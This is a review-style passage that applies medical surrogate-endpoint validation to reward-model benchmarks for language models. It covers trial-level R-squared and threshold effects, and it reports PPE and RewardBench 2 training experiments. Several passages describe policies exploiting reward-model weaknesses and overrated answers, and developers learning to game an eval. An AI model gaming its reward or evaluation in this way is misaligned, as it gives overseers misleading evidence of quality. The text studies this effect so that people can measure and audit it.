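$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{d_{ab}^2}{d_{aa}\,d_{bb}}$$

where $d_{aa}$ and $d_{bb}$ are the variances of the two effects across trials and $d_{ab}$ is their covariance. A value of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the final outcome exactly, and 0 means that it is no help. The calculation needs several randomised trials that measured both.

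R-squared doesn't show whether the surrogate and the outcome move in the same direction, so one also has to look at the slope. Suppose there were two more drugs like the invented one. One raised the surrogate by 1 and changed the outcome by −1.5, and the other raised the surrogate by 3 and changed the outcome by −4.5. The trial-level R-squared would be 1, but a rise in the surrogate would reliably predict harm.

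For ovarian cancer, the team found a trial-level R-squared of 0.94 and an individual-level R-squared of 0.89, and accepted time to progression as a surrogate for survival. They had only four trials, too few for the method, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial. All four trials compared the same drug combinations, so the high values are weak evidence that the surrogate would work for other treatments. For the eye disease, the trial-level value was 0.69 and the individual-level value was 0.48, which the team judged too low.

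A high individual-level association does not guarantee a high trial-level one. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, give an example from breast cancer. Some patients have drug treatment before surgery. They have a pathological complete response if a pathologist finds no invasive cancer in the tissue removed. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse, other cancer events or death of those without one (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But the trial-level R-squared was only 0.03, which means that a drug's effect on complete responses barely predicted its effect on these later events.

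The review offers two explanations besides direct effects of treatment. Patients with less aggressive cancers tend to do well on both measures whatever the treatment, which creates a correlation across patients that the drug doesn't cause. Doctors also react to the surrogate. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response, those patients may catch up, and survival may be the same for both drugs despite their different response rates. This can happen even if the drug affects survival only through the surrogate.

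### The surrogate threshold effect

In 2006 Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a nonzero effect on the final outcome. It gives doctors an estimate of how large an improvement in the surrogate has to be before it is likely to help patients, which R-squared doesn't provide. To find it, researchers fit a line through the results of past trials and draw a 95% prediction interval around it, the range likely to contain the result of a new trial. The threshold is the effect on the surrogate at which the lower edge of this interval reaches zero.

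Five invented trials illustrate the calculation:

| Trial | Effect on surrogate | Effect on final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 2 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 1.5 |
| D | 4 | 2.4 |
| E | 5 | 2.3 |

The line of best fit runs through the origin with a slope of 0.5, so each point gained on the surrogate predicts a gain of half a point on the final outcome. The trial-level R-squared is 0.86.

If a new drug raises the surrogate by 2, the predicted benefit is 1.0, with an interval from −0.3 to 2.3, so the drug might do nothing or cause some harm. If it raises the surrogate by 4, the predicted benefit is 2.0, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.3. The lower end of the interval reaches zero when the drug raises the surrogate by about 2.6, which is called the surrogate threshold effect. These figures treat the drug's effect on the surrogate as known exactly. A real trial only estimates that effect,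 so the estimate has to exceed the threshold by some margin.

Much of the uncertainty comes from having only five trials. If a very large number of trials had given the same line and scatter, the threshold would be about 1.4. Molenberghs and colleagues therefore distinguish a surrogate's potential validity from its practical validity. They want the threshold to lie well within the range of effects that real treatments achieve.

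Few researchers report it. Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints*, found that only 4 of 63 studies reported it and only 40% gave a confidence interval for their correlation.

### Real values and official thresholds

Cancer researchers have calculated the trial-level R-squared for many surrogates. In the table below, the final outcome is overall survival except in the first row, where it is survival without relapse or another cancer event. Disease-free survival is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Biochemical failure is a rise in PSA, a blood protein, and often means that prostate cancer has returned.

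| Cancer | Surrogate | Trials | Trial-level R-squared (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, drugs before surgery | Pathological complete response | 12 | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) |
| Breast, HER2-positive, drugs after surgery | Disease-free survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |
| Prostate, localised | Metastasis-free survival | 26 | 0.78 (0.59–0.89) |
| Prostate, localised | Biochemical failure | 25 | 0.38 (0.11–0.64) |
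| Bowel, advanced, older trials | Progression-free survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) |
| Bowel, advanced, later analysis | Progression-free survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) |

The prostate results come from a meta-analysis of 75 trials by Gharzai and colleagues, which The ASCO Post's *Meta-analysis of Intermediate Clinical Endpoints as Surrogates for Overall Survival* summarises. In the radiotherapy trials, the value for biochemical failure was even lower, at 0.21, while metastasis-free survival stayed at 0.78. Gharzai and colleagues had set a minimum of 0.7, and only metastasis-free survival passed it across all the trials.

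Metastasis-free survival correlates with the final outcome partly because a death from any cause counts as an event in both. When researchers counted only metastases, R-squared was 0.24. In *Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy*, Roy, Romero and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in 11 trials with 10,741 patients. Time to PSA recurrence had an R-squared of 0.16, which rose to 0.56 when deaths from other causes also counted as events. A surrogate that contains part of the final outcome will correlate with it to some extent even if the rest of the surrogate is uninformative.

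How high a value should be is a matter of convention. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefits of treatments for the public health system, set out its rules in IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011). They use the correlation $R$ between treatment effects, which has to be squared for comparison with the table:

- If $R$ is at least 0.85 (an R-squared of 0.72), including the lower end of its confidence interval, the surrogate is valid.
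- If $R$ is 0.7 or less (an R-squared of 0.49), the surrogate is invalid and an effect on it proves nothing.
- In between, validity is unclear, and a drug's effect on the surrogate counts as proof only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies beyond the surrogate threshold effect. An 80% interval beyond the threshold gives a weaker "indication".

These are the best verdicts available, and IQWiG downgrades them when the validation study is less reliable. It also acknowledges that no threshold is generally accepted. Cooper and colleagues used IQWiG's scheme alongside another, which gives its top grade to any surrogate with an R-squared of at least 0.6 at both levels.

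The lower end of the interval corresponds to an $R$ of 0.77 for metastasis-free survival and 0.82 for disease-free survival in breast cancer, so both would fall into the unclear group under IQWiG's strict rules.

Even a good surrogate can easily fail the test when there are few trials. In the invented example $R$ is 0.93, but with five trials an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to nearly 1. Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated surrogates with a true correlation of 0.85. With five trials of 1,000 patients each and fairly strong treatment effects, the threshold method gave a proof of validity only about 40% to 60% of the time, depending on the statistical correction, and the correlation method did worse. Buch and Schönstein work for a drug company and favour looser rules, but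 a shortage of trials makes these methods hard for anyone to use.

### One disease and one class of treatment

Judged by correlation alone, progression-free survival in the older bowel cancer trials is the only surrogate in the table that would clearly meet IQWiG's standard for validity. Its R-squared later fell from 0.98 to 0.46. In the older trials, patients whose cancer progressed had few further treatments. Buyse and colleagues suggested in a 2022 review that more effective later treatments weakened this correlation, since a patient whose cancer progresses early may now still live a long time.

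How well a surrogate predicts survival can also depend on the type of treatment, even when the disease and the surrogate stay the same. Roy and colleagues compared three ways of intensifying radiotherapy for prostate cancer, using PSA recurrence or death from any cause as the surrogate for survival. For adding a short course of hormone therapy, the surrogate threshold effect was a hazard ratio of 0.69, so the treatment had to cut the rate of recurrence or death by at least 31% before a survival benefit could be predicted. Prolonging hormone therapy had to cut the rate by at least 71%. They could not find a threshold for higher doses of radiation.

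The invented trial helps explain why. The downward shift of 5 was a direct effect of the treatment, and measuring the surrogate could not have revealed it. A line fitted to past trials includes the side effects and other direct effects of the treatments tested. It can predict the result for a new drug that works in a similar way, but a drug with a new mechanism may have different direct effects.

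IQWiG therefore warns against assuming, without testing, that a surrogate validated for one disease or type of treatment is valid for another. Molenberghs and colleagues describe the usual compromise, which is to accept the surrogate for new drugs of the same class. They admit that deciding what counts as the same class is subjective and takes clinical expertise.

A meta-analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants found that larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in heart disease, stroke and death, though the benefits differed between drug classes. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, use this meta-analysis to justify blood pressure as the surrogate in a trial of renal denervation, a procedure that disables nerves to the kidneys. They add that more evidence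 is needed on whether the relationship also holds for a procedure.

### Grading the evidence and reporting it

A single R-squared says little about the quality of the evidence behind it. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) grades that evidence for bowel cancer. A letter, A or B, stands for the quality of the data source, and points are added for:

- similarity of the disease setting across trials (up to 3)
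- consistent definitions of the surrogate and of the final outcome (up to 3 each)
- the number of trials (up to 4)
- the individual-level association (up to 2)
- the trial-level association (up to 8)

The trial-level association thus counts four times as much as the individual-level one. Two reviewers graded 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for overall survival. Disease-free survival after treatment of earlier-stage colon cancer scored at least A18 in every evaluation, with a median R-squared of 0.92. IQWiG had also seen high correlations for it in 2011 but considered the two available studies too unreliable to prove anything. In cancer that had spread, progression-free survival scored between B6 and A15, with a median R-squared of 0.55, and tumour shrinkage scored between B6 and A13, with a median of 0.33.

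Readers of a trial can apply such grades only if they know that its main outcome is a surrogate. In a sample of trials published in 2005 and 2006, only 37 of the 109 reports with a surrogate as the main outcome discussed whether it was valid. To improve reporting, Manyara and colleagues published two checklists in July 2024 that extend standards many medical journals already use. CONSORT-Surrogate has 11 items for reports of finished trials. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) describes the other checklist, which has nine items for the plans that researchers write before a trial.

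Under both checklists, researchers should name the final outcome that the surrogate replaces, explain why they used a surrogate, and give the evidence that it is valid for this treatment, disease and population, or say that there is none. They should also state whether they chose the trial's size to detect an effect on the surrogate large enough to predict a benefit, and whether the trial is large and long enough to reveal harms. The checklist for plans adds a question about which other surrogates the team considered, to discourage cherry-picking.

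The checklists improve disclosure, but they don't set a minimum standard of validity or specify which statistical test to use. They also include an item on whether researchers told participants, before they enrolled, that the trial would measure a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues searched for a published trial that reported this but found none, so they wrote their own example.

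## What would that test look like for reward models?

The trial-level test needs many comparisons, each with an effect on the surrogate and an effect on the final outcome. For reward models, a researcher can make one comparison by training the same starting policy against two reward models, A and B, with the same prompts, training method and settings. Suppose that A scores 78% on a benchmark and B scores 72%, and that, when people judge the results, the policy trained with A beats a fixed rival 55% of the time and the policy trained with B beats it 51% of the time. The effect on the surrogate is 6 percentage points and the effect on the final outcome is 4. Repeating this with other reward models gives the paired effects needed to calculate a trial-level R-squared.

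### Matching the parts

| In medicine | For reward models |
|---|---|
| Treatment | A reward model together with the training run that uses it |
| Control | The same training run with a reference reward model |
| Effect on the surrogate | Difference in benchmark score |
| Effect on the final outcome | Difference in downstream performance |
| Class of treatment | Runs with the same starting policy, training method and type of reward model |

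A test of reward models has no exact counterpart to the individual patient in a clinical trial. A trial treats hundreds of patients in each group, so chance differences between them largely average out. A training run usually produces one policy, and a second run with the same reward model but a different random seed may produce a somewhat better or worse one. Evaluating a policy on more prompts measures that policy more precisely, but measuring how much policies vary between runs requires repeating the training.

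Comparing every reward model with the same reference means subtracting the reference's benchmark score from all the benchmark scores and its downstream performance from all the downstream results, which leaves the correlation unchanged. A plain correlation between benchmark scores and downstream performance therefore measures the trial-level association, as long as the runs differ only in the reward model. Frick and colleagues used this design for their validation on Chatbot Arena, although they don't describe it in terms of surrogates. They trained every policy from the same base model and checked which of their benchmark's metrics agreed best with the votes.

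### Benchmark score and training reward

Two numbers could serve as the surrogate, and they are easy to confuse. The benchmark score measures the reward model and is available before training. The training reward is the average score the reward model gives the policy's answers during training, and it measures the policy.

The training reward is closer than a benchmark score to what doctors mean by a surrogate endpoint. The glossary in the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016) classes surrogate endpoints that are biomarkers as response biomarkers, which show that a person has responded biologically to a treatment. The training reward rises as a policy is trained, much as cholesterol falls when a patient takes a statin. But each reward model has its own scale, so developers can use the training reward only to compare stages of one run,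 or runs against the same reward model. Choosing between reward models requires a common scale, which a benchmark supplies.

A reward model may do well on a benchmark's pre-written answers but mis-score the answers the policy learns to write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says a reward model must be reliable both on existing labels and in the regions that optimisation "will actively seek out".

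Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use AI predictions as surrogates. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers a model trained to predict heart failure from the electrocardiograms (ECGs) of untreated patients. To evaluate a treatment, researchers would compare the model's predictions from ECGs taken before and after it. High accuracy on untreated patients isn't enough, because the treatment may change the risk of heart failure in a way that doesn't show on the ECG, and researchers can't tell from the ECGs alone whether this has happened.

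With language models, researchers can at least collect some of the missing outcomes cheaply. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) treat a language model judge's score as a surrogate for a more expensive verdict, and check whether the relationship between the two still holds for each new policy. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and took GPT-5's verdicts as the truth. A relationship fitted on a base policy correctly predicted the average quality of three other policies, but its predictions for a deliberately unhelpful policy were too high by 0.31 on average. This can happen even when the prompts stay the same, because a policy can adopt a style that the judge overrates.

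Their condition is weaker than Prentice's because only the average has to be right, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The check also needs answers from the finished policy, so it comes too late to help a developer choose which reward model to train with.

### Where the comparison fails

A surrogate endpoint describes the state of the patient, but a benchmark score describes an instrument, the reward model. The FDA-NIH glossary has a separate term, analytical validation, for showing that a test has acceptable sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and precision, which it says "is not validation of the item's usefulness". Pairwise accuracy is much the same kind of evidence, and the accuracy of a cholesterol test would not be used as a surrogate for a patient's survival. Unlike a cholesterol test, a reward model is also part of the treatment, because its scores steer the training,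 so a more accurate one might well produce a better policy.

Prentice's fourth criterion, which compares treated and untreated patients with the same value of the surrogate, can't apply literally. Reward model A scores 78% on the benchmark and B scores 72%, so no policy trained with A can be matched on score to a policy trained with B. Training a policy doesn't change the score either, so the score can't be a step on the path from treatment to outcome.

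*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) shows how badly a surrogate measured before the treatment can fail. In a well-known experiment, 445 people either received job training or served as controls. The analysis used their earnings in 1975, the year before the programme began, as a surrogate for their earnings in 1978. Even with the real 1978 earnings of a fifth of the participants, the surrogate method underestimated the $1,794 benefit by 92%.

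The training was assigned at random, so earnings in 1975 could not show what it achieved. A benchmark score is more promising because it describes the treatment rather than the recipient, and it differs between the two arms. It is perhaps more like a drug's potency in a test tube, which may help predict the drug's effect in patients.

Training also favours answers that the reward model overrates, because they score well. Drugs don't select for measurement errors in this way. Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol, but it didn't favour patients whose HDL tests read too high. Suppose that each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scoring answer out of 16 will score 2.5 points above a typical answer, with 1.25 points coming from quality and 1.25 from error.

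The closest medical case is a rule that chooses each patient's treatment by its expected effect on a surrogate. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) warns that such a rule can harm the true outcome, and defines "surrogate regret" as the expected loss compared with the rule that is best for the true outcome. Unlike a doctor, who chooses among a few treatments, a policy can produce a practically unlimited number of answers.

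A trial-level analysis would reflect the damage from this search, because the damage lowers downstream performance in the runs being analysed. The result would apply to new runs that optimize about as strongly against the reward model, much as a surrogate validated for one class of drug applies to that class.

### Four kinds of validity

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that applies trial-level surrogacy to reward models. Some recent work on language models does borrow from the medical literature, such as *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), which draws on surrogate outcomes and clinical trial phases to propose a staged evaluation of medical language models.

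In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite Prentice and test whether a judge's rating of how a coding agent worked adds information beyond the visible result and the cost. Across 1,255 attempts, ratings from four smaller judges did not measurably improve predictions of a hidden quality test. Ratings from the largest judge improved them slightly, raising the chance of ranking a good attempt above a bad one by 5 percentage points. Because the study concerns single attempts, it is closer to a test of the individual-level association than of the trial-level one.

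The closest match is *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, October 2026), a Spotify paper about products built on language models. Schultzberg asks when a company can release a change, such as a new prompt or a different model, after testing it only offline. An offline test, or eval, scores sample outputs. The alternative is an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one, then compares an outcome the company cares about. Each product change corresponds to a clinical trial.

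Schultzberg lists four kinds of validity that an eval can have. The right-hand column applies them to reward models, which the paper doesn't discuss.

| Kind | What one compares | Counterpart for reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | A judge's verdicts and people's verdicts on single outputs | Pairwise accuracy |
| Cross-system | Rankings of different models by the eval and by people | Whether a reward model ranks chatbots as people do |
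| Unit-level | Surrogate and outcome for the same user within one trial | Whether the reward accounts for the whole effect of one training run |
| Trial-level | Effects on the eval and on users, across many changes | Whether differences in benchmark score predict differences in downstream performance |

Developers usually have evidence only of output-level or cross-system validity. Frick and colleagues measure output-level validity, and they also measure cross-system validity by comparing each reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots with the ranking from human votes. Even these two kinds of evidence can disagree. Gehrmann notes that metrics for generated text can rank whole systems well and individual outputs badly, or the reverse.

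### Why mediation isn't required

Schultzberg uses two invented sets of trials to prove that neither unit-level surrogacy, in Prentice's sense, nor trial-level surrogacy implies the other.

In one set, the surrogate meets Prentice's criteria in every trial. The treatment raises the surrogate by $\alpha$, which is 1 or 2. The final outcome is the surrogate multiplied by $\beta/\alpha$, plus noise, where $\beta$ is 1 or −1. The treatment therefore changes the outcome by $\beta$, and it does so entirely through the surrogate. Chance sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately, so four kinds of trial are equally common:

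| Effect on surrogate ($\alpha$) | Multiplier ($\beta/\alpha$) | Effect on final outcome ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

The treatment is as likely to harm as to help whether the surrogate rises by 1 or by 2, so knowing its effect on the surrogate doesn't help predict which it will do.

In the other set, the treatment in each trial shifts the surrogate and the outcome by the same amount, and separate noise affects each. The effect on the surrogate therefore predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly. But Prentice's fourth criterion fails, because the surrogate is only a noisy sign of the shift. If a treated and an untreated patient have the same surrogate value, their expected outcomes still differ.

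A benchmark score can therefore fail Prentice's test and still be a good guide to which reward model to use. Only data from many training runs can show whether it is a good guide.

### Noise weakens the observed correlation

Researchers never see the true effects. An eval uses a limited number of tasks and an A/B test a limited number of users, so both estimates contain noise, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. With enough past changes, the observed R-squared approaches

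$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = \kappa_S \, \kappa_T \, R^2_{\text{trial}}, \qquad \kappa_S = \frac{d_{aa}}{d_{aa} + \sigma_a^2}, \qquad \kappa_T = \frac{d_{bb}}{d_{bb} + \sigma_b^2}$$

where $d_{aa}$ and $d_{bb}$ are again the variances of the true effects on the surrogate and the final outcome, and $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the average noise variances of their estimates. Each $\kappa$ is a reliability, the share of the observed variance that is real.

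Schultzberg's running example is an invented customer support chatbot. The true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, so the reliability is 0.8. For the share of customers whose problem the chatbot resolves, both variances are 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true R-squared is 0.6, the observed one will be about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, which could easily lead an analyst to dismiss a fairly good surrogate.

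The remedy is to subtract the noise variances before calculating R-squared. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R-squared of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.5, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, and the corrected estimate was too high by 0.03.

The same formula applies to reward models. If a reward model gets 80% of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts right, its score has a standard error of just under one point. If the true scores of the reward models in a study had a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability of the benchmark scores would be about 0.97. The downstream scores are probably noisier, because they also include random variation between training runs. A standard error based only on the number of test prompts would omit this variation, and the corrected R-squared would still be too low.

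The correction can also overshoot. It assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, which may not hold if the eval and the outcome share data. In Schultzberg's simulations, a true R-squared of 0.6 came out as 0.98 when the errors were correlated at 0.5. This is another reason to keep benchmark prompts separate from downstream tests, as Malik and colleagues tried to do.

Selection can have a similar effect. If a company runs A/B tests only on changes that already did well on the eval, the correction may subtract more variance than the data contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this turns an R-squared of 0.6 into 1. Training only with high-scoring reward models would create the same problem.

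Bias in the eval is harder to remove than noise, because adding tasks doesn't reduce it. A judge that recognises 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones shrinks every effect to 85% of its true size if it is equally accurate on the old and new versions. This doesn't affect the correlation. But if the judge recognises only 87% of the good outputs from the new version, and 65% of that version's outputs are good, a true gain of 2 points is measured as a loss of 0.25 points (0.85 × 2 − 3 × 0.65). A language model that labels a benchmark could similarly distort the comparison of two reward models if it favoured the same kinds of output as one of them.

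### Ship, test or kill

Schultzberg uses the corrected figures to derive a rule for new changes. The company ships a change without an A/B test if, given the eval result, the probability that it doesn't benefit users is at most a chosen limit, such as 10%. It drops the change if the probability of a benefit is at most 10%. Otherwise it runs an A/B test. For reward models, the equivalent choices would be to adopt or discard one based on its benchmark score, or to test it in a training run.

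The calculation assumes that the true effects follow a joint normal distribution. In the chatbot example, the average change raises the eval score by 0.5 points and resolved problems by 0.05 points. Each further point on the eval predicts another 0.093 points of resolved problems, with a standard deviation of 0.22 around the prediction. An eval gain of 2.94 points therefore predicts a benefit of 0.28 points, which leaves a 10% chance of no benefit. The 2.94-point gain is the threshold for shipping, which Schultzberg calls the surrogate threshold effect, after the medical measure.

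The threshold for rejecting a change is a fall of 3.02 points. The rule ships 14% of changes, rejects 6% and sends the other 80% to an A/B test. If the true R-squared were 0.3, it would send 97% to an A/B test.

The rule also needs enough past changes to learn from. In simulations with a 5% limit and 100 past changes, an average of 3.3% of shipped changes did no good, but the rate exceeded 5% in a fifth of the simulations.

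The past changes must also be of the same kind as the new one. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change, and within each class the eval has no relationship with the outcome. One class averages −3 on both measures, the other averages +3, and the variance within each class is 1. Pooling the classes gives an R-squared of 0.81. The same could happen if a researcher pooled training runs that used small policies and weak reward models with runs that used large policies and strong ones.

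### Random audits

Once a company follows the rule, it stops collecting outcomes for the changes it ships or drops under that rule. If large eval gains no longer helped users, the remaining A/B tests would hardly show it. Schultzberg therefore recommends audits, which are A/B tests on a random share of the changes the company would otherwise have shipped under the rule.

In a simulation, improvements of more than 2 points on the eval brought users less and less benefit from the seventh period onwards, as might happen if developers had learned to exploit the eval. Without audits, 31% of shipped changes then did no good, although the rule was supposed to limit this to 10%. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs, whereas auditing 40% of the changes due to ship detected it in 96%, typically after three or four periods.

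A laboratory that chose reward models by benchmark score would see how policies turned out with the reward models it adopted, but not with the ones it rejected. Its audits would have to include an occasional training run with a rejected reward model chosen at random.

### A trial on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article by counting clicks. After exclusions, the analysis covered 183 headline changes, each from a different experiment. The eval was GPT-4o-mini's rating of how clearly each headline described what readers would get.

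The measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 for the eval and 0.74 for clicks, but the corrected R-squared was only 0.023. A new headline would have needed to gain 134 points to ship at the 10% limit, and the largest possible gain was 100. The rule therefore required an A/B test for all 183 changes.

We can learn little from this about evals that match their outcome better, since a headline can attract clicks by withholding the point of the story. But it does show that the rule defaults to testing when the surrogate is uninformative. Schultzberg also analysed ten types of headline change separately, but each had only 9 to 27 examples, too few to establish a relationship or rule one out. The 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues tested with PPO would be a similarly small sample.

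## Do benchmark scores predict how good the trained models are?

Benchmark scores are good predictors of which reward models will do well in best-of-N sampling, and they help identify very poor reward models before training. They are much less useful for picking the best of several decent reward models to train a policy. In some experiments, higher-scoring reward models produced worse policies. The main evidence comes from the PPE and RewardBench 2 training experiments, and several experiments from late 2025 and 2026 add to it.

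### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

In an experiment published in October 2024, Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models that scored well on the original RewardBench. They used each one to train the same policy, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with DPO.

The untrained policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Chatbot Arena users had written 7,000 of the prompts, and the rest came from tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Each reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, its top-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn place in its ranking. The random draws were the same for every reward model, so if the draw for a prompt was fifth place, each model's fifth-place answer was the rejected one. The DPO settings were also the same, so apart from chance, the nine policies differed only because the reward models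 had ranked the answers differently.

Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine policies with one another and with three unaltered Llama models. The team used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the 12,190 votes into Arena Scores. On this scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes.

| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's human votes | Rank correlation with people over 20 chatbots | Arena Score of the trained policy (95% interval) |
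|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| None (untrained policy) | – | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 (1166–1185) |
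| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 (1163–1180) |

The choice of reward model mattered. The best policy scored 38 points higher than the untrained one, enough to win about 55% of votes against it. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model from the same family, scored 1228, so training with the best reward model closed about three quarters of the gap between the small model and the large one. Four of the nine trained policies scored slightly below the untrained one, but their intervals overlap with its interval, so training may have made no difference to them. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

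Plain pairwise accuracy on human votes agreed best with the Arena Scores of all the benchmark's measures. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77, while the accuracies and Arena Scores in the table above give 0.71. Accuracy on the correctness half of the benchmark also predicted the Arena Scores, though less well, and mathematics was the most useful of its five subjects. When the team adjusted the Arena Scores for answer style, their correlations with the human-vote measures fell slightly, while those with the correctness measures did not change.

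The correlation with the Arena Scores rose when the team compared reward models on one of their lower category scores instead of their average, and it peaked at 0.80. The category scores were accuracies for six types of prompt, such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics, put on a common scale. The team suggests that a policy can exploit any area in which its reward model is weak.

How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots (its cross-system validity) had almost no relationship with how well its trained policy performed. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ordered the 20 chatbots in PPE almost exactly as people did, better than any of the other eight reward models. Yet it had the lowest accuracy on single votes, and its policy finished near the bottom. OffsetBias was the worst of the nine at ordering chatbots, but its policy came fourth. Frick and colleagues think this is because the measures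 differ in granularity. Errors on single answers can average out over thousands of comparisons between two chatbots, but DPO trains on single pairs.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena Scores. The team had picked reward models that scored near the top of that benchmark, so the differences among them were small. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether RewardBench scores can be used to distinguish good reward models from bad ones.

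### What the vote experiment leaves open

Frick and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one policy and one training method, and that DPO may require different qualities in a reward model than PPO does. The reward models only ranked answers that the untrained policy had already written, so the experiment was closer to best-of-16 than to PPO.

The benchmark also had an advantage that other benchmarks would lack, because its human votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. A developer whose users differ from Chatbot Arena's could expect a weaker correlation.

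The correlation depends heavily on the two most accurate reward models, both called Athene, which also produced the two best policies. Among the other seven, it is only 0.28. Some of the people who built the Athene models also co-wrote PPE, but users voted blind, so this doesn't make the votes less trustworthy. With nine policies and dozens of combinations of measure and category to choose from, the best correlation will also tend to be higher than it would be in a new experiment.

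### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 in June 2025 with many more reward models and without human voters. For best-of-N, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, which covered mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, following exact instructions and general chat. They then calculated its best-of-16 result on each test, using each of the 113 reward models in turn to select the answers.

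The average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on the seven tests. Of the benchmark's six domains, factuality predicted the average best. The mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. Correlations were lower for IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, and PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Results on these two tests also correlated less with results on the other tests, so no general score could have predicted them very well.

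One reason for the high correlation is that the benchmark and the outcome are almost the same task. In RewardBench 2, a reward model mostly has to find the one correct answer among four, and in best-of-16 it has to find a good answer among 16. Best-of-16 involves no training, so random differences between training runs don't add noise to the result.

The choice of policy also contributed to the high correlation. The team tried stronger policies, including the finished Tulu 3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but these got so many answers right that it mattered less which answer the reward model picked, and results on the different tests stopped correlating with one another. The team chose the weaker policy because it gave a clearer signal. That is reasonable for comparing reward models, but a developer who already has a strong policy shouldn't expect a correlation as high as 0.87.

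### Seventeen reward models in PPO

For their PPO experiment, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models they trained themselves. They again started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and measured each trained policy's average score on nine tests. Before PPO, the model scored 54.1. Ai2's DPO version of the model, which was trained on the same preference data as many of the reward models, scored 60.3.

In the table, "same lineage" means that the reward model, like the policy, started from a Tulu 3 8B model. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so their numbers aren't comparable.

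| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, familiar prompts, decent scores | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Same lineage, familiar prompts, poor scores | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Same lineage, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

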